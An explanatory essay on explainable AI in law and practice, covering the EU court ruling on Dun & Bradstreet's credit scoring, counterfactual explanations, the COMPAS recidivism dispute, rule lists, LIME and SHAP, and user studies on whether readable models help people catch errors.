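The judges were fairly strict about the mismatch between the good score and the refusal. CK can demand the profile that the scoring company supplied to the phone company if she never received it. If that profile differs from the score she was given, the scoring company has to explain the difference and how it reached the result that led to the refusal. In this report's terms, the Court requires faithfulness. An accurate account of an equally weighted score doesn't help CK if a different calculation decided her case.

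The judgment is less helpful on how CK could find out whether the decision was really based on the information she was given. The Vienna court had asked whether that information must allow her to determine this. The Court of Justice answered that another part of the same article lets her check whether her personal data are correct, and repeated that the explanation must cover what the company actually applied. It neither adopted nor rejected the comparison list.

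Dun & Bradstreet had argued from the start that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to data if access would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret, or other people's data, must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge who had the formula and the list could also run the check that CK can't, although the Court mentioned only weighing interests.

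### The nearest case that passes

In paragraph 62 the Court suggested an easier way to comply. For profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could accept an explanation that told CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. Companies like this method because they can use it without revealing the formula.

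Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, write the search as

minimise θ(δ) subject to h(x + δ) = approve

where x is the applicant's facts, δ is a set of changes to them, h is the model and θ is the cost of the changes, usually some measure of distance. The 2017 version merges the goal and the cost into one quantity:

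minimise ℓ(h(x + δ), approve) + λθ(δ)

Here ℓ measures how far the output still is from approval, and λ sets how much a large change counts against a candidate. The program starts near the applicant's facts, runs the model, adjusts the facts in whatever direction lowers the total, and repeats. For a neural network, the program uses calculus to find that direction. Tree-based models have no slope to follow, so programs commonly generate many random variants, keep the best and vary those again. The company then describes the final δ in words.

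The answer depends on θ. Ana, the applicant from the first lender, has 80 points and needs 90. Each on-time payment is worth 2 points, and each thousand euros of income is worth 1. The table shows three changes that would each bring her to exactly 90, and how far away each one is under four measures of distance, with the nearest in bold.

| Measure of distance | Five more payments | 10,000 euros more income | Four payments and 2,000 euros more |
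|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, one payment counting as 1,000 euros | **5** | 10 | 6 |
| Straight line, same units | 5 | 10 | **4.5** |
| Sum of the changes, one payment counting as 5,000 euros | 5 | **2** | 4.4 |
| Number of facts changed | **1** | **1** | 2 |

Every entry describes a true counterfactual. We can't tell from the model whether making a payment is as hard as earning 1,000 euros, so the company has to decide. Under the last measure, it also has to break a tie.

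That choice can matter in court. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. This is useless as advice but could be evidence of age discrimination. If 5,000 euros more income would also have secured the loan, the lender can write a truthful letter that mentions income and leaves out age.

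Finding the nearest case can also be hard. Artelt and colleagues survey the known results and conclude that the problem is NP-hard for most kinds of model, which means no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. The exceptions include decision trees and models whose output only rises or only falls as a feature increases. For some other models, they prove that even getting close to the smallest change is hard. So a lender with a complicated model often can't promise that the change it names was the smallest one that would have worked.

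Common search programs don't always give consistent answers either. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rate the popular program DiCE 5 out of 5 for citing only facts that influence the output, but 1 out of 5 for stability, partly because it starts from random points. Two similar applicants could plausibly get quite different advice. The scores are the researchers' judgements from reading the literature, not measurements.

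### Why following the advice may not work

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and says she should raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so that she reaches that balance at 34.

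The bank's statement is about a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $14,000. When the applicant reapplies, she will be 34 and earn $55,000, which the statement doesn't cover. Suppose the bank's model is a small decision tree that requires $13,000 from people under 34 and $20,000 from everyone else (I invented these thresholds). If she follows the letter's suggestion and reapplies with $14,000, the bank will refuse her again because at 34 she needs $20,000.

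Günther and colleagues name three things that she has taken for granted:

- *Monotonicity*: once the model approves someone, raising a feature further never loses the approval. In the invented tree this is true of the balance and false of age.
- *Stability of the counterfactual*: there is a box around the suggested case, a range for each feature, inside which the model approves everyone. Here the box covers people under 34 with more than $13,000, whatever they earn.
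- *Stability around the input*: there is a box around the applicant inside which the model refuses everyone and the same change would get each of them approved. Here it covers people under 34 with between $3,000 and $13,000, all of whom would pass with $10,000 more.

Stability conflicts with finding the nearest case. The smallest sufficient balance is exactly $13,000, but at that balance a $20 bank charge would lose her the loan. The extra $1,000 in the bank's advice is more than the minimum, but it makes the advice more useful.

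Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual without either kind of stability carries no information about how a complex model treats anyone else. The proof uses the fact that a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points. For any model and any finite number of other applicants, some continuous model gives those applicants the same outputs and also approves the suggested case, so learning about that case rules out nothing. Monotonicity in one feature doesn't help, because it adds only a line of cases, and a randomly drawn applicant has no chance of falling exactly on it. A box does restrict the model, because it has volume and a random applicant can fall inside it.

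Their remedy is an *explanation card*, which describes the boxes in plain words. For the invented bank it might read: "This advice holds if you reapply before you turn 34 with at least $13,000. Your income makes no difference." One of their real cards is for a tree trained on German credit data. Its advice is to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks, but this holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few people would guess. A card also fits paragraph 62 better than a lone counterfactual, since the Court spoke of the *extent* to which a variation would have changed the result.

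The cards have limits. Günther and colleagues drew up the loan card for a decision tree, where every split on the path to a decision gives one side of the box. Boxes are much harder to find in other models. They also haven't yet tested whether applicants understand the cards. A bank may also replace its model during the two years the woman is saving. Artelt and colleagues describe a stricter search that accepts a change only if it works under every plausible version of the model, but someone has to decide which versions are plausible.

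### Reasons or justifications

Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. How a person reaches a conclusion differs from how they defend it. We expect a judge, for example, to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. A Polish judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert has decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. Attributions and weights are useful to developers. When Górski and a colleague showed lawyers the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP, the lawyers weren't sure how to interpret it.

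I think there is a good deal in this.

 

If Dun & Bradstreet had truthfully told CK that her address lowered her score, she still wouldn't know why an address is relevant to her ability to pay 10 euros a month, or whether the company was entitled to use it. EU consumer credit law requires lenders to rely on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances. The kind of letter Górski wants would have to show that the lender did so.

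The best reply rests on the Court's phrase "actually applied". A justification can be lawful and well argued and have nothing to do with the decision. A higher court can overturn a judgment if the judge's written reasons are bad, but a scoring model will go on marking people down for their address even if the letters explaining its decisions cite income. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, and concedes that such models sometimes invent facts. The language model would also have had no part in the decision. CK had already received an account that sounded reasonable but didn't match the refusal, and a more persuasive defence of equal weighting would have made the mismatch harder to spot.

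Górski concludes that the right to explanation covers both a legal justification and a technical explanation, which is a milder position than the paper's title. The two are compatible if the lender first establishes what the model used and then justifies using it.

### Which rights apply now

The GDPR right that CK relied on is in force, but it covers only fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice read that condition broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Górski, an agency's score itself counts as the decision if the agency's client "draws strongly" on it. The right can therefore apply to a scoring company even when someone else sends the refusal.

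Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one for credit scoring, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. But the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Górski concludes that credit applicants must therefore rely on Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive instead. That provision entitles them to a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and risks.

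It is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It did not postpone Article 86, so on a literal reading the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it did postpone the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to apply to until December 2027. A person who wants an explanation could answer that the article refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

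The amended Article 111 applies the Act to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private firm that leaves its scoring system unchanged could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't cover it even in 2028. The GDPR right has no such exemption. In the United States, Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

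## Predicting reoffending with a secret score or a short rule list

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime within two years. Northpointe, now called equivant, sells it to courts and jails across the United States. Like Dun & Bradstreet, Northpointe keeps its calculations secret, but its scores can affect whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail.

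The scores draw on a questionnaire with 137 items, which staff fill in from interviews and criminal records. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the items concern a defendant's needs and aren't used to predict risk. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, quote the formula for violent crime from Northpointe's guide for practitioners:

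violent risk score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

COMPAS places people on named axes and adds up the results, much as a credit scorecard does. It is opaque because Northpointe doesn't publish the weight w for each axis or how it turns answers into positions.

This secrecy causes practical problems. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, who later found a mistake on his COMPAS form. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in the preprint of the same article, he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. They also point out that the risk scores ignore the current charge, which a judge can't correct for without knowing about it. For example, a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier crimes on record got the lowest possible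 score.

### ProPublica's regression

The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court and jail records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016, compares the scores with whether people reoffended, which doesn't require knowing how COMPAS works. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

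ProPublica also tested whether COMPAS rated otherwise similar people differently by race. It fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants, with the COMPAS rating (low versus medium or high) as the outcome. The regression is a *stand-in model*, a readable model fitted to the outputs of an opaque one to explain them, so it is a post-hoc explanation of COMPAS.

Being under 25 added 1.308 to the log-odds of a medium or high rating, each prior offence added 0.269, and being Black added 0.477. The regression gives a white man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and doesn't reoffend an 18% chance of a medium or high rating. A Black man of the same age and record has a 26% chance. ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this difference.

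COMPAS can't have computed this sum, because one of the regression's inputs is whether the person later reoffended. ProPublica included that input to compare people who turned out equally risky. This is reasonable for measuring a disparity, but the coefficient on race then describes a pattern in the scores and doesn't show that the program responds to race. ProPublica reported that race isn't one of the 137 questions, so any dependence on race would have to come through the answers to those questions.

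### The dispute over race

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias and called the regression models misspecified. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica's statistics were faulty. Rudin, Wang and Coker later identified a specific fault in how the regression handled age.

They reconstructed the effect of age from the lowest score at each age. This assumes that COMPAS adds up separate terms and that only the two age terms can lower the total. The score of someone with no criminal record and no other risk factors then depends on age alone, so if the data include such a person at most ages, the lowest scores trace out the age term. These scores follow a curve, not the straight line that the formula in the guide implies. The violent score falls by 0.205 a year up to about age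 22, by 0.070 a year until the mid-thirties, and more slowly after that.

ProPublica's regression has only three age groups, so it treats everyone under 25 alike. On the reconstructed curve, the violent score drops by 0.92 between ages 18 and 24, nearly as much as the 1.12 it drops between ages 24 and 44. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within each age group, the regression would have attributed part of the effect of age to race.

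Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Boosted trees had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.521 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This conclusion also rests on stand-in models. The researchers had none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. One item is about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answers could well carry information about race. All four kinds of model they tried also predicted slightly better with race than without it. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. I think they showed that ProPublica's regression doesn't establish a dependence on race, but they didn't rule one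 out.

Northpointe's reply supports the reconstruction of the age curve, at least in part. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote the company as saying that the guide gave "a clearly informal description" and that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. They answered that the description is an equation. They had wrongly written in their preprint that ProPublica used a straight line for age, but they could correct this in the published article because ProPublica's method was public.

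The unequal error rates don't prove that the score uses race either. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and nobody else. Its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, even though age is its only input. People may still think the rule is unfair, but they can all see that the dispute is about using age.

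A direct test would be to run COMPAS twice on the same person with one answer changed. Outsiders couldn't do that, so they had to infer how it worked from a fixed set of scores for people who differed in age, criminal record, race and the missing answers all at once.

### A list of three rules

A program called CORELS produces models short enough to memorise. Rudin and colleagues give this example of its output:

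1. If the person is male and 19 or 20, predict arrest.
2. If the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

They don't recommend using the rule list, and its flaws are easy to find. For example, it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for an 18-year-old man with the same record. Nobody could find a flaw like that in COMPAS by reading Northpointe's guide.

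CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is a penalty that keeps the list short. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the program uses a method called branch and bound. It builds lists from the top down. Once a rule has decided a case, later rules can't change the result, so any mistakes made so far are permanent. Suppose the best complete list found so far gets 33% of cases wrong with three rules, and λ is 0.01. Its value is 0.36. Another list has only two rules so far, but these already get 35% of all cases wrong, so every way of finishing it will have a value of at least 0.37. The program can discard all of those lists without looking at them. When it has either examined or discarded every possibility, it has proved that no list does better.

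The proof shows only that the list is the best by this objective, given the past cases, the conditions the program could choose from (such as "19 or 20") and the chosen λ. It doesn't show that the list is fair, or that it will be the best one for next year's defendants.

By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was right about 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65%. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time. These figures are approximate, since *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important problem with the two-year data. Rudin and colleagues say that readable models, including rule lists of this kind, are as accurate as black-box machine learning on the Broward records. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a linear model with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS.

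### LIME, a stand-in for one case

ProPublica's regression was meant to describe COMPAS's treatment of everyone. LIME, the post-hoc method that highlighted age in the loan example, fits a stand-in around a single case. It generates variants of the case, runs the opaque model on each one, gives more weight to the variants closest to the original, and fits a linear model. The explanation consists of the coefficients β that minimise

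Σ wᵢ × [h(zᵢ) − β₀ − β·zᵢ]², with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/σ²)

where h is the opaque model, zᵢ is a variant, dᵢ is its distance from the original case and β₀ is a constant. The width σ determines how quickly the weights shrink with distance.

The choice of width can reverse LIME's explanation. An opaque model gives Dan, an invented 30-year-old defendant, a 40% risk of reoffending. When only his age is changed, the model gives 60% at 20, 39% at 29, 41% at 31 and 20% at 40. Suppose LIME uses these five ages.

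| Width σ | Weight of ages 20 and 40, relative to 29 and 31 | Coefficient on age, in percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.002% | +1.0 |
| 5 years | 1.9% | −1.0 |
| 10 years | 37% | −1.9 |

With a width of 3 years, Dan's lawyer would learn that being older counts against Dan, but with a width of 5, that it helps him by the same amount. Both coefficients correctly fit the same model. The narrow one describes a small rise around 30, and the wide one describes the general decline from 20 to 40. If the report gives only "age: −1.0", the lawyer can't tell which of these it describes.

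Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, make the same complaint about local approximations in general, including SHAP. Users typically don't know how accurate the approximation is or how far from the case it holds. They propose a small decision tree that decides the easy cases itself and passes the hard ones to an opaque model. The path through the tree is the actual reason for any decision the tree makes, and everyone who follows the same path gets the same prediction. People whose cases go to the opaque model at least know that no readable reason exists.

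### What one local explanation rules out

Dan's lawyer presumably wants to know what the model would predict for him in a year's time, or what it predicts for other people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out when an explanation supports any inference about such other cases. They start with all the models that the recipient considers possible and keep those that give the known prediction for this case. From these, they then keep only the models that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is *uninformative* if, for any finite number of randomly drawn cases, the smaller group can with probability 1 still produce every pattern of predictions that the larger group could.

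A gradient, which gives the slope of the model's output at one point, is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is smooth, because the slope can change in a tiny region around Dan without affecting the predictions for any other finite set of people. The paper treats LIME as a variant of the gradient. If the recipient also knows limits on how steep the model is and how fast its slope can change, the gradient becomes informative, because the slope at 30 then restricts what the model can predict at 31.

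SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative once the recipient knows a maximum depth. It is uninformative even for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP gives such a model's contributions for Dan exactly, but the curves can jump anywhere, so the contributions may be completely different for someone one day older. A printed scorecard avoids this problem because it shows the whole curve. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results for gradients and SHAP hold for any finite number of them.

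Counterfactuals do better if they are the nearest ones, meaning that no smaller change would have reversed the decision. Everyone closer to Dan than the counterfactual then gets the same result as he does. Practical search programs don't guarantee that they will find the nearest counterfactual.

Under this strict standard, an explanation fails if any model in the class could have produced it, even a contrived one that no training procedure would find. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future work, and they accept that local explanations are useful for debugging and exploring data. But a defendant usually knows nothing about the model's complexity, so the result fits Dan's position quite well. Günther and colleagues also note that a malicious provider can manipulate local explanation methods to make a biased model look unbiased.

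### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin's 2019 article used ProPublica's regression as a warning. *Stop Explaining Black Box Models and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, a summary from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, gives the example of a defendant who receives the automated explanation "This model predicts you will be arrested because you are black" when the model doesn't explicitly use race. Rudin maintains that a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one on well-prepared tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. One argument is that many different models often predict about equally well, so one of them may well be simple. Someone who trains an opaque model and then approximates it never looks for that simple model.

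The explainable boosting machine matched or beat XGBoost on income, card fraud and heart disease, which supports Rudin. In a related study, *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations*, Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023) trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, and obtained readable rules in two ways. GLocalX merged local explanations of the forest into rules that stand in for it. JRip, a rule learner from the 1990s, learned rules directly from the data without using the forest.

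| Data | JRip: accuracy | JRip: agreement with forest | GLocalX: accuracy | GLocalX: agreement with forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 96% | 76% | 94% |
| German credit | 71% | 81% | 70% | 76% |
| Mortality | 82% | 84% | 79% | 82% |
| COMPAS | 78% | 84% | 76% | 80% |

JRip agreed with the forest more often than the rules meant to explain it. The comparison favours JRip somewhat, because it learned from 80% of each dataset and GLocalX from only 20%. Still, rules that had no access to the forest matched its output in 96% of the income cases, which means that high agreement is poor evidence that a stand-in has found the model's reasons. (The 78% on the COMPAS data shouldn't be compared with COMPAS's own 65%, as the article doesn't make clear whether the rules predict new crimes or the risk score.)

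The study doesn't report the forest's own accuracy, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy someone would lose by using JRip instead. In a second test, an additive model agreed with the opaque model more often than a local method called MAPLE did on five of six datasets. On the sixth, bank marketing, MAPLE agreed 82.5% of the time and the additive model 80.7%.

Schwartz and colleagues are less optimistic than Rudin. They describe a tension between accuracy and readability, and their hybrid trees are useful only if the opaque model does better on some of the cases it receives. The two views are partly about different models. People call both small trees and additive models with dozens of curves readable, but a tree small enough to read at a glance can lose accuracy on a table of data where the additive model would not.

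Reoffending is also an easy case for Rudin's claim. If the recorded facts leave most of the outcome unexplained, a complicated model can't predict it much better than a simple one. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such records as an ordinary benchmark without considering how the criminal justice system produces them. None of these tests covers photographs or text, where the inputs are pixels or words and someone first has to create the named axes.

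### Equally good models, different reasons

The two sets of rules for the income data had little in common. One GLocalX rule predicts a high income for people aged 41 to 49 who work at least 57 hours a week, while one JRip rule predicts it for married people with capital gains of at least $5,178. Statisticians call this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

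Here is an invented example with 100 defendants:

| Group | People | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Young, with prior offences | 20 | 16 |
| Young, no prior offences | 20 | 10 |
| Older, with prior offences | 20 | 10 |
| Older, no prior offences | 40 | 8 |

One court predicts rearrest for everyone who is young, and another predicts it for everyone with prior offences. Each rule is right about 68 of 100 people. Both courts predict rearrest for a young man with prior offences, one because of his age and the other because of his record. Only the first court predicts it for a young man without prior offences.

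As with the two census models earlier, each explanation is true of its own model, but it leaves out why the court chose that rule when an equally accurate one would have treated the second man better. An auditor of a readable model therefore has to ask about the alternatives as well. When two models are equally accurate, the court can also choose the fairer or simpler one. Alexandra Chouldechova, who wrote one of the replies to Rudin and colleagues, cautions that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in an opaque one.

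This is a bigger problem for post-hoc explanations, because if two stand-in models agree with COMPAS equally often and only one uses race, at least one gives the wrong reasons, and the scores alone can't show which. Rudin and colleagues mention an analysis by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici that addresses this by finding, among all the models that closely approximate COMPAS, the ones that depend on race the most and the least. This range reflects the uncertainty better than ProPublica's single coefficient, though it still covers only models built from the facts that outsiders could obtain.

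## Whether people catch errors in a readable model: pneumonia and apartment prices

One of the main arguments for readable models is that people can find their flaws, as with the three-rule list for predicting arrests. In a project on pneumonia patients, researchers found a dangerous pattern by reading the model. But in experiments on apartment prices, people who could see a model's formula were often worse at correcting its biggest mistakes than people who couldn't.

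### Asthma and the risk of dying

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks made the best predictions, but a rule-learning program produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia.

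Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that used the model's prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that was saving them.

The team was sure that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. The team knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also got faster treatment and so looked safer than they were. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight.

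Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. The model has 46 curves, one for each fact about a patient, and 10 two-way tables. On every curve, values above zero raise the predicted risk and values below zero lower it. The value for patients with asthma was below zero, so having asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can see that this is odd without knowing any statistics.

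The researchers also found patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients got care earlier. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the science association AAAS, explains that the old rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Someone had apparently recorded all normal rates as zero.

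An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The expert can't estimate the new value from the data, because the asthmatics in it usually got intensive care. Removing asthma from the data and retraining is less predictable, because the curves for correlated facts such as wheezing may change to include some of asthma's effect.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem. The asthmatics among them also got intensive care, so rating asthmatics as low-risk would improve the model's test score.

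Caruana and colleagues compared models' accuracy on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUROCs, as in the credit comparisons.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with two-way tables | 0.858 | 0.783 |
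| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks beat logistic regression on these pneumonia data by about 0.02, which would put them close to the additive model. Readable models don't always come this close to opaque ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model scored 0.917 and an additive one 0.900.

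The readmission model is also much harder to inspect, because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Someone checking the model this way could easily miss a mistake like the asthma one.

### A true reason that could kill someone

"Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" is a completely faithful explanation, because changing "asthma" to "no" and rerunning the model raises the predicted risk. But the explanation doesn't mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

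Whether asthma is a good reason to predict a low risk of death depends on how the prediction will be used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer but not a hospital making treatment decisions. An insurer presumably wants to know how patients will do under the usual care, and asthmatics do well. A hospital needs to know what would happen if it sent them home, which would take away the care that keeps their death rate low.

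In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes explanations from interpretations, which people often also call explanations. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the *explanation* is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. The *interpretation* is what the light means for the driver, which is that the car needs a mechanic. The asthma curve gives a doctor the explanation, but only knowledge of how hospitals work gives the doctor the interpretation, which is that asthmatics survive because hospitals treat them intensively.

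### One bedroom, three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people on a crowdwork site estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and with one exception the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price. Differences in people's behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

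The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. They practised on ten apartments whose real prices they learned afterwards, then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured three things:

- how far the guess was from the model's prediction, which shows how well someone can simulate the model;
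- how far the person's own estimate was from the prediction on ordinary apartments, where following the model was usually wise because it was more accurate than people were;
- the same distance on two odd apartments, where the model's price was far too high.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One of the odd apartments had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000.

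People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, people with no model gave the most accurate estimates.

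The other experiments tested possible explanations.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to the US median | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | None found |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about odd layouts | Harmful without the warning, none found with it |

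The third experiment also measured *weight of advice*, which is how far people move towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

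Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the first two experiments, the difference may also have come from asking people to guess the model's prediction. People who couldn't see the formula wrongly expected the model to allow for the layout, so they guessed a low prediction. That guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, and may have lowered it. The fourth experiment left out the guessing, and people who saw the formula still did worse, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. The effect of the warning also fits the distraction theory.

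### Looking for faults and getting on with the job

The researchers read the model's formula to find apartments it would misprice. Being able to read it helped them see that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, which they point out would have been harder with an opaque model. Like Caruana's team, they were examining the model itself, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments and had the formula on the screen as well.

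The fault in the pneumonia model is also easier to see, because the asthma curve looks wrong to anyone who knows medicine. In the apartment formula, $350,000 for a bathroom in Manhattan isn't obviously absurd. The main problem is that the formula has no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and a person can read every number in it carefully without noticing the omission.

The pneumonia case is weaker evidence than the experiments in one respect. Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma pattern when they trained the additive model, and nobody knows how many other faults they overlooked. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) could measure how often people missed faults because they had created the faults themselves. They trained an explainable boosting machine to predict hourly bike rentals from too little data,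 which produced implausible curves, such as one where strong winds increased demand. After a learning phase with feedback, 42 people answered questions about where the model was most wrong and chose the right part of a curve 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

They still predicted rentals better than the model, with an average error of 99 bikes compared with 121 for the model. But everyone saw the curves and got feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the curves helped. People who could ask a chatbot about the curves did no better than people with a written guide.

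An auditor who finds a fault by reading the model could warn the people who use it. In the apartment experiments, that would mean flagging every home with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The fourth experiment suggests that such warnings help, but its participants saw only a few apartments, and people who saw warnings all day might start to ignore them.

### Named features on the screen

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested models that first estimate a few named features and then decide from those alone. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the model's features included "time pressure". In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species, and the features included "striped chest". The model was wrong about two of the ten items each person saw. The table shows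 how often people were right.

| Task | No help | Prediction only | Prediction and features | Features that people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

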